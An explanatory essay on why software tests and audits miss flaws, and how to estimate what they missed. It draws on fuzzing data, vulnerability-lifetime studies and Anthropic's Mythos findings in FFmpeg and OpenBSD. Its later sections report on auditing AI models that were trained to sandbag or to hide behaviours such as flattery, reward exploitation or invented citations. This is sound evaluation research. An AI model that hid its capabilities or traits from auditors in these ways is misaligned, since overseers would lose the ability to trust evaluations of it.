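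Static analysers examine code without running it, so unlike fuzzers they don't need an input that reaches the flawed line. But computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no analyser can correctly determine whether every possible program has a given kind of flaw, so designers must accept false alarms, missed flaws or both. Many commercial tools give no warning in doubtful cases, because developers stop reading reports that are usually wrong. Analysers also lack rules for most mistakes in a program's own logic, such as a payment function that skips the balance check.

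### Manual review

Human reviewers can find such mistakes because they know or can work out what the program is for. Detecting one means explaining how the code goes wrong, and the reviewer usually confirms the explanation by making the failure happen.

Time and attention are the main limits on testing and audit. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* studied teams that hunt for vulnerabilities and found evidence that a team is more effective when it works breadth-first, surveying many targets before going deep into any of them. This is a sensible way to find the most flaws per hour, but it leaves the least time for a flaw that takes days to understand. Reviewers also have to take some assumptions on trust because nobody can check every one in a million lines of code. A flaw that depends on a plausible but wrong assumption can therefore escape many reviewers.

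### A line that ran five million times

A line of code that divides one number by another fails only when the divisor is zero. A coverage report lists the line as tested after a single test. But if the divisor is effectively a random 32-bit number, five million runs have only about a 0.1% chance of including a zero.

Something similar happened in FFmpeg, a library that many video services and players use to decode video and that testers have fuzzed heavily for years. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format. According to Anthropic's accompanying announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tools had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching the problem.

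The decoder divides each frame of video into numbered sections and records in a table which section each block of pixels belongs to. It reserves one number to mean "no section". A frame could have so many sections that a real one received the reserved number, and the decoder would then treat empty space as part of the picture and write outside its memory. Ordinary video has only a handful of sections per frame, so random changes to it almost never produce enough sections to trigger the flaw. Coverage feedback helps little, because a frame with a thousand sections runs much the same branches as a frame with ten. Some fuzzers also count how often each branch runs, but only coarsely. AFL, one of the most popular, treats all counts above 127 alike.

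If the five million hits were independent trials, the rule of three would put the chance of triggering the flaw below about 1 in 1.7 million per trial, with 95% confidence. That bound would apply only to the inputs that the fuzzers produced, and an attacker can construct a file specifically to trigger the flaw. The hits may also represent far fewer independent trials. If the line runs once for every block of 16 by 16 pixels, five million hits amount to about 600 frames of high-definition video. Anthropic gives no source or counting method for the five million figure.

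A later change to the code can turn a harmless mistake into a vulnerability. FFmpeg's developers made this mistake in 2003, when they added the H.264 decoder, but it only became a vulnerability in 2010, when they reorganised the code around it. An auditor who reported in 2009 that the decoder had no such vulnerability would have been right, but the same report would have been misleading a year later. Vulnerabilities often develop gradually like this. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that, in a large sample, producing a vulnerability took an average of at least four separate changes to the code.

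Carlini and colleagues don't consider the FFmpeg flaw critical and think it would be hard to turn into a working attack. Their search also found several other vulnerabilities in the library. It took several hundred runs of the model and cost roughly $10,000.

### Twenty-seven years in OpenBSD

The oldest flaw in the same report was in OpenBSD, an operating system that often runs firewalls and has a strong reputation for security. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver confirms which pieces have arrived. In 1998 OpenBSD added selective acknowledgement, or SACK, which lets the receiver report gaps so that the sender resends only the missing pieces. The code checked that the end of each reported range was valid, but did not check the start. An attacker could remotely and repeatedly crash the system by sending an invalid start, which could put the system in a state its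 programmers had believed impossible.

The patch from OpenBSD (2026) adds two checks. One rejects ranges with a bad start, and the other confirms that a pointer isn't empty before the code uses it. In an older comment just below the second check, the programmers wrote that the pointer is not empty, so a reviewer who reached the dangerous step would have found a note beside it that it was safe.

At least one outside team had studied this function. In 2019, after Netflix found flaws in how Linux and FreeBSD handled network traffic, two researchers at the security company Check Point looked at how other systems implemented SACK. *TCP SACK Security Issue in OpenBSD* (Plevinsky and Vainshtein, 2019) describes the function step by step, including its check of each incoming range against the state of the connection. The researchers discovered that an attacker could make the list of gaps so long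 that the machine slowed down, and OpenBSD limited the list to 128 entries. The check they described was the incomplete one, but the older flaw stayed in the function for almost seven more years.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that static analysis, fuzzers and auditors all missed the flaw. Fuzzing had little chance of finding it because a fuzzer would have had to produce a starting point extremely far from the real gap, as Plura points out in *OpenBSD 7.9*, an article for the German technology publisher Heise.

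The successful search was simple to set up. Anthropic's researchers put the source code and a running copy of the software in a container without internet access, and asked the model, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, formed guesses, tested them on the running program, and reported either a flaw with a demonstration or no flaw. The researchers gave each run a different file to concentrate on so that the model wouldn't find the same flaw hundreds of times, starting with the files it had rated most likely to contain something interesting. A final run checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. The method combines reading the code, as a manual reviewer does, with testing the running program, as a fuzzer does, which may be why it found a flaw that both had missed.

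A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced the SACK flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues rightly say this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. A single run would very probably have missed the flaw.

Anthropic sells access to its models, so it has an interest in making their discoveries sound impressive. In *BSD's Cannot Ignore LLMs*, a message to a user group for OpenBSD and related systems, Cuza (2026) called the report "effectively an advertisement", though he took the underlying problem seriously. Outsiders also couldn't check most of the results when the report came out, because over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unrepaired. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased reports, which will eventually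 prove that it had the documents in April 2026, but not that their contents are correct.

The OpenBSD flaw is easier to check, because its maintainers confirmed and repaired it. They describe it much more drily than Anthropic does, saying that network packets with invalid SACK options "could crash the kernel", the core of the operating system. Plura notes that OpenBSD classed the three-line patch as a reliability fix rather than a security fix, and that probably nobody ever used the flaw in practice. OpenBSD still counts only two remotely exploitable holes in its standard installation in 30 years. Whether the crash was a vulnerability therefore depends partly on whose security policy one applies. A company whose firewall a stranger could crash at will would presumably call it one. Plura doubts that the flaw was as dramatic as Anthropic made it sound, but still calls it impressive.

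### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an encryption library that a large share of the world's web servers use. Its most famous flaw, Heartbleed, was in a minor feature for keeping connections alive. The code did not check the message length that the other computer supplied, so it could send back pieces of private memory, including passwords and keys. A contributor submitted the feature at the end of 2011, and an OpenSSL developer reviewed and accepted it, but neither noticed the missing check. OpenSSL released the code in March 2012, and two years later a Google engineer and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the flaw.

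Automated tools missed Heartbleed for other reasons. Reading too much memory rarely crashes a program, so a fuzzer without a sanitizer could have triggered the flaw repeatedly without detecting it. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck ran a fuzzer with a sanitizer and found the flaw within hours, though he already knew there was a flaw to find. The static analyser Coverity gave no warning either, because it didn't treat the length as data from the network. Its makers were working on a new rule within days of the announcement. In both cases, a small change to what the tool counted as a detection helped more than any amount of extra testing would have.

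### Ten audits of Euler Finance

Euler Finance was a lending service made up of *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically. In March 2023 an attacker took about $197 million from it, and later returned nearly all the money. According to news reports, six firms had done a total of ten audits of Euler over the previous two years.

The flaw was in a function that Euler added in 2022, so no earlier audit could have found it. The function let customers give away part of their deposits without checking that they could still cover their debts. Omniscia, one of the six firms, said after the attack that the function had not been in the scope of any of its audits. Sherlock, which had also insured Euler, accepted that its own reviewer had examined the change in July 2022 and missed the flaw. The function's audit record was therefore closer to one audit than ten.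 If each audit had a 60% chance of finding the flaw, one audit would miss it 40% of the time, while ten independent audits would all miss it about once in 10,000 times.

### Telling the causes apart

Linux's USB drivers are a good example of code that tests failed to exercise. To reach much of this code, a fuzzer has to imitate a plugged-in device. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) recounts that one researcher reported a batch of USB flaws in 2017 and another in 2019. A different team then built a new tool for imitating devices and found still more flaws, in versions of Linux that others had already fuzzed extensively. The paper concludes that "already fuzzed" can be misleading even for a small part of a complex system.

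| Cause | Example | Effect of more tests of the same kind | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | Euler's new function, for the earlier audits | None | An audit of the current version |
| Never exercised | Linux USB drivers | Small | A coverage report, then a new way to reach the code |
| Exercised but not triggered | FFmpeg's video decoder | Real but slow | Inputs chosen by reasoning about the values that matter |
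| Seen but not recognised | OpenBSD in 2019, Heartbleed | Small | A new check, or a reader with different assumptions |

Testers can look for the first two causes in their own records. The scope statement lists what they meant to examine, and a coverage report lists the code their tests ran. The other two causes don't show up in these records. If tests have run a line a million times without a failure, the record looks the same whether the line is sound or fails only on a value that was never tested. Similarly, a reviewer's signature on a function looks the same whether the function is sound or the reviewer missed a flaw.

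### How long vulnerabilities last

Larger samples give a better idea of how long flaws usually survive. In 2010 Jon Corbet, who writes about Linux development, examined 80 security flaws in the Linux kernel and found that they had gone unnoticed for roughly five years on average, according to *Security bug lifetime* (Kees Cook, 2016). Cook extended the analysis to later years.

Alexopoulos and colleagues studied 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++. They defined a vulnerability's lifetime as the time between the change that introduced it and the change that repaired it. The repair is usually easy to date, but the introduction is not, so for most of the vulnerabilities they estimated it with a weighted average of the dates when developers had last changed the lines in and around the repair. This estimate can be wrong by years for a single vulnerability,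 but over the 1,171 cases for which they knew the true dates, it overestimated the average lifetime by only 117 days.

| Project | Median lifetime | Average lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (the basis of Google's Chrome browser) | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |
| FFmpeg | 2.3 years | 3.0 years |
| Firefox | 3.0 years | 3.7 years |
| Linux kernel | 3.7 years | 4.7 years |
| OpenSSL | 6.9 years | 7.1 years |
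| Tcpdump (a network monitoring tool) | 8.9 years | 8.7 years |
| All vulnerabilities | 3.0 years | 4.1 years |

By this measure, Heartbleed was caught early. It lasted a little over two years, about a third of the median for OpenSSL. FFmpeg has one of the shortest medians of the 11 projects, but one of its vulnerabilities lasted 16 years.

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, which means that the probability of a vulnerability lasting longer than t days is about

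e^(−t ÷ 1,501)

Under an exponential distribution, a vulnerability's chance of being repaired in the next year doesn't depend on its age. Among the vulnerabilities that somebody eventually repairs, about 22% of those still present at any moment will be gone within a year, whether they are one year old or eight. Up to about 14 years, the pooled data show no sign that flaws that have escaped a longer search are better hidden and so less likely to be found in the following year. Beyond 14 years the formula fits badly, so we can't use it to estimate how rare a 27-year-old flaw is.

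Older studies reached similar conclusions using different methods. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) examined 140 vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD over seven and a half years. It found that 62% were already in the earliest version studied, from 1998, and that these old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Reports of them became less frequent over the period, which suggests that fewer were left to find. The SACK flaw was in the code for most of that time, but it isn't among the 140 because nobody had found it yet.

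In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 attack programs, each built on a vulnerability that someone had found and kept secret from the software's makers. On average, 6.9 years passed between private discovery and public disclosure. A quarter of the vulnerabilities became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart estimated that in a typical year outsiders rediscovered and disclosed only about 6% of such a collection. Defenders can therefore get clean results for years while someone else holds a working attack.

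### Older flaws and better tools

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that, despite better tools, the average age of vulnerabilities at the time of repair rose by about 43 days a year. This could mean that developers now introduce few new flaws and are mostly clearing out old ones, but the researchers think it more likely that developers are introducing flaws at least as fast as they repair them, while the code as a whole gets older. If developers were introducing few new flaws, the share of young flaws among the repairs should shrink and the distribution of ages should change shape, but it stayed exponential and merely stretched.

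They also looked for the effect of modern fuzzers, which are best at finding memory errors and which open-source projects began to use widely around 2016. The average lifetime of vulnerabilities in Linux kept rising over the years, and the trend for memory errors didn't differ significantly from the trend for other flaws. Fuzzers would be expected to raise the average lifetime of memory errors at first, by finding old ones, and then lower it by catching new ones quickly. That pattern didn't appear, but the initial rise may not have ended, since new fuzzing methods kept arriving. Four of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities with known dates were memory errors in Linux that had lasted more than 13 years, and a fuzzer found two of them, both in USB drivers.

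### The cost of the next discovery

Running the same fuzzer for longer finds new flaws at a rapidly falling rate. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws, but finding each additional flaw in a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines. For example, if each new flaw requires twice as many machines as the last, finding ten more requires 1,024 times as many.

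A simple model makes this plausible. If a flaw shows on a fraction p of the fuzzer's inputs, the chance that it doesn't show in n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The fuzzer will almost certainly find the flaw if n is much larger than 1 ÷ p and miss it if n is much smaller. After a billion inputs, then, it has found most flaws that show more than once in a billion inputs and few of the rarer ones. Now suppose that the program has five flaws that show between once in a billion and once in ten billion inputs, five that show between once in ten billion and once in a hundred billion, and so on. The fuzzer needs about ten billion inputs in total to find the first five and about a hundred billion to find the next five. Twice as many machines will still find any single known flaw in half the time, because its p is fixed.

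Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding new flaws after a month on 25,000 machines. It rents a hundred times as many, finds five more critical flaws and repairs them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find another five in a month, and even then might find fewer. This is a rare case in which a clean result protects against attackers as well as accidents, because the attacker, like the defender, needs many more machines to find each new set of flaws.

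Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by rescaling the times they had recorded, as if twice the machines would do everything in half the time. Coordinating many machines wastes some effort, so the true cost should be higher. A larger limitation is that their result assumes the attacker uses the same fuzzer. A new method makes different flaws easy to find, so its first discoveries can be cheap even in code where the old method has stopped finding anything. FFmpeg had been heavily fuzzed for years when Anthropic spent about $10,000 on it and found several vulnerabilities. The rising cost of one method is therefore poor evidence that few flaws remain.

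### Are the famous survivors typical?

A list of flaws that survived testing can't show that testing is ineffective, because it leaves out the flaws that testing removed. The OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Heartbleed flaws became famous because they were old or severe, while a bug that a fuzzer catches the day after a programmer introduces it doesn't make headlines. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* describes Anthropic's examples as "hair-raising anecdotes".

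Testing has removed many flaws. By 2020, according to Böhme and Falk, Google's fuzzing had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects. Alexopoulos and colleagues count over 3,000 Linux bugs that a single fuzzer, syzkaller, found and developers then fixed. They also found that vulnerable code doesn't last as long as other code in the same project. If searching for vulnerabilities had no effect, we would expect both to last about equally long. In Chromium the gap has widened over the years, which the researchers take as a sign that the oldest parts of the code may be maturing.

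The lifetime studies are less selective than a list of famous cases because they include ordinary vulnerabilities, but they still count only flaws with an entry in the public vulnerability database. Most of syzkaller's bugs have no entry, in some cases because developers fixed them before the next release. Leaving out these quick fixes makes lifetimes look too long. The studies also leave out undiscovered flaws, which makes lifetimes look too short, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

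A fairer sample would apply a new search method to many programs that nobody had chosen for their old flaws. Carlini and colleagues describe something close to this. Anthropic regularly tests its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where data enters the code. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest of five severity levels, about one for every 12 entry points. It also took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Two slightly older Anthropic models each produced about 250 to 275 crashes at those levels and took control of no programs.

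Anthropic's benchmark is better evidence than the OpenBSD story that long-tested software commonly contains flaws that a new method can find, although the benchmark is unpublished and a mild crash isn't necessarily a vulnerability. It doesn't show what share of the flaws the earlier fuzzing found, because that would require knowing how many there were originally, including those the new model also missed.

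## Estimating what a test has missed

Testers can't count the flaws a test missed, but they can estimate how many remain or how likely the test was to miss one. They can plant flaws and see how many an audit finds, compare what two reviewers found, count the behaviours a fuzzer has triggered only once, or try reviewers and tools on documented flaws. Similarly, AI evaluators can give a model a capability or trait and check whether the test detects it.

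### Planted flaws

Suppose a company plants 20 flaws in a copy of its program and hires auditors who don't know where they are. The auditors find 15, so the estimated detection rate is

15 ÷ 20 = 75%

Twenty is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 51% to 91%. If the auditors find no real flaw and never raise false alarms, their clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and lowers a 50% probability of a real flaw to 20%. The probability would fall to 33% at the low end of the interval and to 8% at the high end.

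If the auditors also find 9 real flaws, the program probably had about 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12, so about 3 remain. The ends of the interval give totals of 10 and 18, but this range ignores the role of chance in how many real flaws the auditors found. Even auditors who find all 20 planted flaws could still have a miss rate of 14%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1%, they would have to find all of 299 planted flaws.

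These calculations assume that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. But people can plant only the kinds of flaw they know about, and those are probably the kinds that auditors look for. In the earlier example, auditors find 90% of easy flaws and 30% of hard ones, and real flaws are split evenly between the two. If all the planted flaws are easy, a clean audit will seem to lower a 50% probability of a flaw to 9%, when the correct figure is 29%. Auditors who know about the planting may also search harder than usual, or stop when they have found a plausible number of flaws.

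Programmers automate the planting of flaws with *mutation testing*. A tool makes many small changes to a program, one at a time, and counts how many of the altered versions fail the program's tests. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, notes that some of these changes are very hard to detect and others impossible. A change may, for example, have no effect on what the program does. This count can therefore make a set of tests look worse than it is.

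### Overlap between two reviewers

Planting takes work, but two independent reviews of the same program can give an estimate without it. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer's 10 flaws can serve as a test of the first reviewer, who found 6 of them, or 60%. If 12 flaws are 60% of the total, the total is 20:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 16, so about 4 remain. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many animals in the next catch are marked.

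The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With 5 shared flaws instead of 6, the estimated total would be 24, and with 7 it would be about 17. The usual error formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 25, so the reviewers may have missed anywhere from none to about nine flaws.

The method also assumes that being on one list makes a flaw no more or less likely to be on the other. This assumption fails when reviewers have the same blind spots. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, 5 of them invisible to both reviewers, and each reviewer independently finds 80% of the other 15. On average, each will find 12, with 9.6 in common. The formula then gives a total of 15, which leaves out the 5 flaws that neither reviewer can see.

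If both reviewers find nothing, the calculation becomes 0 × 0 ÷ 0, which has no value. Two clean reviews could mean that the program is sound, or that it has many flaws and both reviewers are bad at finding them. Without any shared findings, the calculation can't distinguish these cases. The reviewers' record on earlier programs might help. If they found 60% and 50% of the flaws in those programs, and their misses were independent, both would miss a given flaw 20% of the time.

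Finifter and Wagner, in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, provide real data on overlap. Nine professional teams had each written the same small web application in 30 hours for a programming contest. Finifter reviewed the code of all nine, taking between 99 and 256 minutes for each, and confirmed every suspected flaw by exploiting it. He and Wagner then attacked the running applications with Burp Suite Professional, an automated tool that doesn't see the code. The two methods found 91 flaws in total, but only 19 of these were found by both. Their counts give these estimates:

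| Applications | Found by reviewer | Found by tool | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Perl application | 30 | 21 | 18 | 35 |
| The other eight | 41 | 18 | 1 | 738 |
| All nine | 71 | 39 | 19 | 146 |

The estimate of 738 flaws is not credible, since it implies one flaw per 24 lines of code. Seven of the nine applications had no overlap, so the formula gives no estimate for them.

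The overlap was small because the two methods covered different areas. The tool found none of the 16 flaws that affected a whole application, such as insecure password storage. Of the 20 flaws that only the tool found, eight were in ready-made framework code that Finifter had not read. Another eight resembled flaws he had found elsewhere in the same application, so he probably knew how to find them but overlooked them. He may not have known how to find the last four.

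Finifter and Wagner recommend using both methods because each finds flaws that the other misses. But that difference also makes the overlap between the two methods' results a poor guide to how many flaws remain. The estimate is too high when methods tend to find different flaws, and too low when they tend to miss the same ones.

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, doubts that there is a total number of vulnerabilities to estimate. He argues from the theory of computation that no general method can list all of a program's vulnerabilities, and that modern software always has more to find. The security policies that decide what counts as a vulnerability also change over time. He therefore recommends spending on fast repairs and on systems that can withstand attacks, rather than trying to find every flaw. His argument is a good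 reason to distrust a claim that exactly four flaws remain, but a weaker objection to measuring how often a test finds flaws of a stated kind, because that doesn't require a complete list.

### Behaviours that a fuzzer has seen once

A fuzzer that finds no flaws still leaves a record of what the program did. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats this record as ecologists treat a survey of insects in a rain forest. Each input is an insect, and its species is defined by the path it takes through the program and whether the program crashes. If many species appear only once in a survey, there are probably many others that do not appear in it at all.

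The *Good-Turing estimate* makes this precise. The probability that the next input will show a new behaviour is about

f₁ ÷ n

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours that the fuzzer has seen exactly once. To see why, pick any one of the n inputs and imagine that it had come last. Its behaviour would have been new at that point only if no other input had shown it. That is true of f₁ of the n inputs.

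Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images, with a sanitizer to detect memory errors, and the library never crashed.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
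| Expected wait for a new path | 1 minute 36 seconds | About 15 minutes |

A crash would have been a new behaviour, so the chance that the next input causes one should be no higher than the chance that it takes a new path. After a day, the estimated upper limit is 8 in 10 million.

For crashes alone, the rule of three gives a limit about 30 times lower. But it assumes that the fuzzer keeps drawing inputs from the same distribution, and AFL doesn't, because it builds new inputs from those that reached new paths. A new path may lead into code where crashes are much more common, so it helps to know how often AFL still finds new paths. Building inputs this way can also make Böhme's forecasts less accurate. Ten minutes into the run, AFL had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. His formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the true figure was 83.3%. Most later forecasts were within a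 percentage point. In tests on six programs, totalling 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

Estimating how many paths are left is harder than estimating the chance of a new one. The formula Böhme uses for this is

f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. After a day f₂ was 42, which gives about 107 unseen paths and suggests that AFL had covered 98% of those it could reach. But AFL found roughly 300 more over the next six days. Estimates like this are difficult to check, because nobody can work out from the code alone which parts of a real program are reachable, as *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) points out.

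All these figures apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files and to flaws that the sanitizer recognises. The FFmpeg flaw needed a frame with far more sections than random changes to ordinary video ever produce. A fuzzer's chance of finding a new path could have fallen almost to zero without the fuzzer getting any closer to that flaw.

Some computer scientists think that testers should not extrapolate at all. Böhme quotes Rushby's 1992 argument that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, but software can behave completely differently on two almost identical inputs. Böhme replies that newer statistical methods don't assume continuity, and that typical programs don't resemble the counter-examples that critics construct. This reply is stronger for accidental failures than for attacks, because an attacker looks for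 the place where a program is not typical.

In practice, people often decide when to stop fuzzing without any such estimate. Böhme describes meeting a company whose fuzzer is used to certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk was acceptable, so individual researchers decided, mostly from experience.

### Reviewers and tools on known flaws

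A program with known flaws can serve the same purpose as one with planted flaws. For a study in the dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, researchers hired 30 people to manually review the code of a small web-based content management system with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. No reviewer found all seven. Their overall effectiveness was low and varied widely. Neither experience nor education predicted who would do well, so a client can't infer an auditor's detection rate from a CV.

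Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between them may have been in willingness to report rather than skill. This matters because false alarms weaken a clean result.

Seven flaws are too few to measure one person's detection rate well. If someone found six of them, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from 42% to nearly 100%. Hiring more reviewers gives a more precise average detection rate for those seven flaws, but it doesn't show how well reviewers would detect other flaws.

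Finifter and Wagner's results allow a similar estimate, with each method's findings serving as known flaws for the other. The tool found 19 of the reviewer's 71 flaws, or 27%, and the reviewer found 19 of the tool's 39, or 49%. The tool's detection rate varied widely by kind of flaw. It found none of the 16 application-wide flaws, yet it did better than the reviewer on SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form or web address. A clean result from this tool is therefore some evidence against SQL injection, but no evidence that the application stores passwords safely.

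A detection rate measured on programs in one language may also be wrong for programs in another. Finifter and Wagner left static analysers out of their study because they knew of none that worked equally well on Perl, Java and PHP.

Known real flaws are more realistic test cases than planted ones, but detection rates measured on them are probably too high, because a list of known flaws leaves out any that everyone has missed.

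### Positive controls for AI evaluations

In a laboratory, a positive control is a sample known to contain the substance a test should detect. If the test comes back negative, something is wrong with the test. People evaluating AI can do the same with a model that has already solved the tasks, or very similar ones. If this model fails, the set-up is probably at fault. A tool might be broken, the time limit too short, or the scoring so strict that it rejects correct answers.

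Testing a model that readily shows an ability only checks whether evaluators can detect the ability when it is displayed. To estimate how often they would miss a hidden ability, they need positive controls, which are models that have the ability but don't display it in ordinary use. They also need negative controls, which lack the ability, to measure false alarms. Suppose a team correctly flags 8 of 10 positive controls and wrongly flags 1 of 10 negative controls. A clean result is then 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.22 times as likely for a model with the ability as for one without it. This likelihood ratio lowers a 50% probability that a model has the ability to 18%. But with only ten positive controls, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 44% to 97%.

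The controls, like planted flaws, have to resemble what the test is meant to find. A test that detects a modest hacking ability in a small model may miss a different ability in a larger one, and a model that can recognise tests may behave differently from all of its controls.

### Auditing models with a hidden trait

Researchers have run several exercises in which auditors examine a model that has a hidden trait, without being told what the trait is. In one exercise, by Marks and colleagues in 2025, four teams of people looked for a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. With only four teams, that result is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

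*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder exercise, which had a much worse outcome. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic studied sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do during a test. Three or four auditors received five models. Two of the models did worse on some tests than they could have, and the other three were benign but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. The auditors had 160 person-hours and could talk to the models, examine their internal activity and compare them with a weaker model that they knew to be benign.

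The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three benign models and missed one of the two sandbagging models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they identified the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues say that one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates. The result does show that such exercises need benign models, because without them the auditors' readiness to flag almost every model would have looked like skill.

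Sheshadri and colleagues could estimate success rates because they used an AI agent instead of human auditors, and an agent can repeat an audit without remembering the answer. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated one model at a time and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

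| What the agent could use | Runs in which it identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model that wrote varied texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a way of altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Extra tools sometimes made the agent perform worse. When it had the records of test conversations, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and many of its questions followed up on ideas from the records. The more "honest" models often reported faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

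The detection rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which group most resembles future advanced models, so an auditor can't simply apply one of these rates to a new model. If false alarms are ignored, a clean result would lower a 50% probability of a hidden behaviour to 30% at the 58.0% detection rate, but only to 44% at the 22.2% rate.

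Some behaviours were also much harder to find than others. With chat alone, the agent identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but always deferring to users in only 17. It identified scepticism about AI regulation in just 1 of 16 runs on one of the models. Repeating an audit is therefore less useful than one would expect from the average success rate. Five independent runs would have an 89% chance of at least one success at a rate of 35.5%, but only a 28% chance at a rate of 1 in 16. Changing tools helped far more in that case, since the agent found the scepticism in 15 of 16 runs with each of two other tools.

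The benchmark measures how often the agent can name a behaviour that is certainly there. It has no benign models and the agent always makes ten guesses, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would declare a model clean or falsely accuse a benign one, and can't show what a clean audit is worth. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours researchers add by narrow training may be easier to detect than behaviours that arise on their own. But they expect better use of the tools to raise the agent's success rates, and a more capable agent might do better too.

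### A clean result with an unknown detection rate

Without a detection rate, nobody can say how much a clean result should change the estimated probability of a flaw. Even if the test never raises false alarms, an estimate of 50% before the test could end up anywhere between 0% and 50% after it.

An unknown false-alarm rate causes a similar problem. Kaur describes a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones. Five such campaigns that all failed would cut the odds of danger by a factor of about 8, slightly less than a single failure of her 90%-and-10% campaign would. She also points out that a measured harm rate depends on the attack method, scoring and choice of prompts as well as the model. A detection rate from one set-up therefore may not hold for another.

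Someone who knows nothing about the detection rate might treat every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If there are no false alarms, n clean runs of the same test then lower a 50% probability of a flaw to

1 ÷ (n + 2)

One clean run lowers the probability of a flaw to 33%, and ten lower it to 8%. If the detection rate were known to be 50%, ten independent clean runs would lower it to 0.1%. The probability falls less when the detection rate is unknown because each additional clean run could also mean that the test can't detect the flaw.

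Running the test on positive controls is a better use of the same effort. If the test detects the flaw in all ten controls, a single clean run on the system itself lowers the probability that the system has the flaw from 50% to just under 8%, slightly further than ten clean runs without controls would. Nine more clean runs would lower it to about 3 in a million, provided the flaw in the system is no harder to detect than those in the controls.

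## What a mathematical proof of absence covers

Every estimate so far has relied on a sample, either of a program's runs or of what a reviewer looked at. Formal verification instead proves that a program meets a requirement on every possible run, so there is no miss rate to estimate for that requirement. Brucker (2026), in *When Pen Testing is Not Enough*, presents it as a way to establish the absence of entire classes of vulnerability but warns that it has practical limits. Most of these limits come from the assumptions behind a proof.

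### A bounds check for every input

Suppose a server holds a message of n bytes, and a client asks for k of them starting at position s. Heartbleed was a failure to check a request much like this one. A safe function could work as follows:

If s ≤ n and k ≤ n − s, send bytes s to s + k − 1. Otherwise, refuse.

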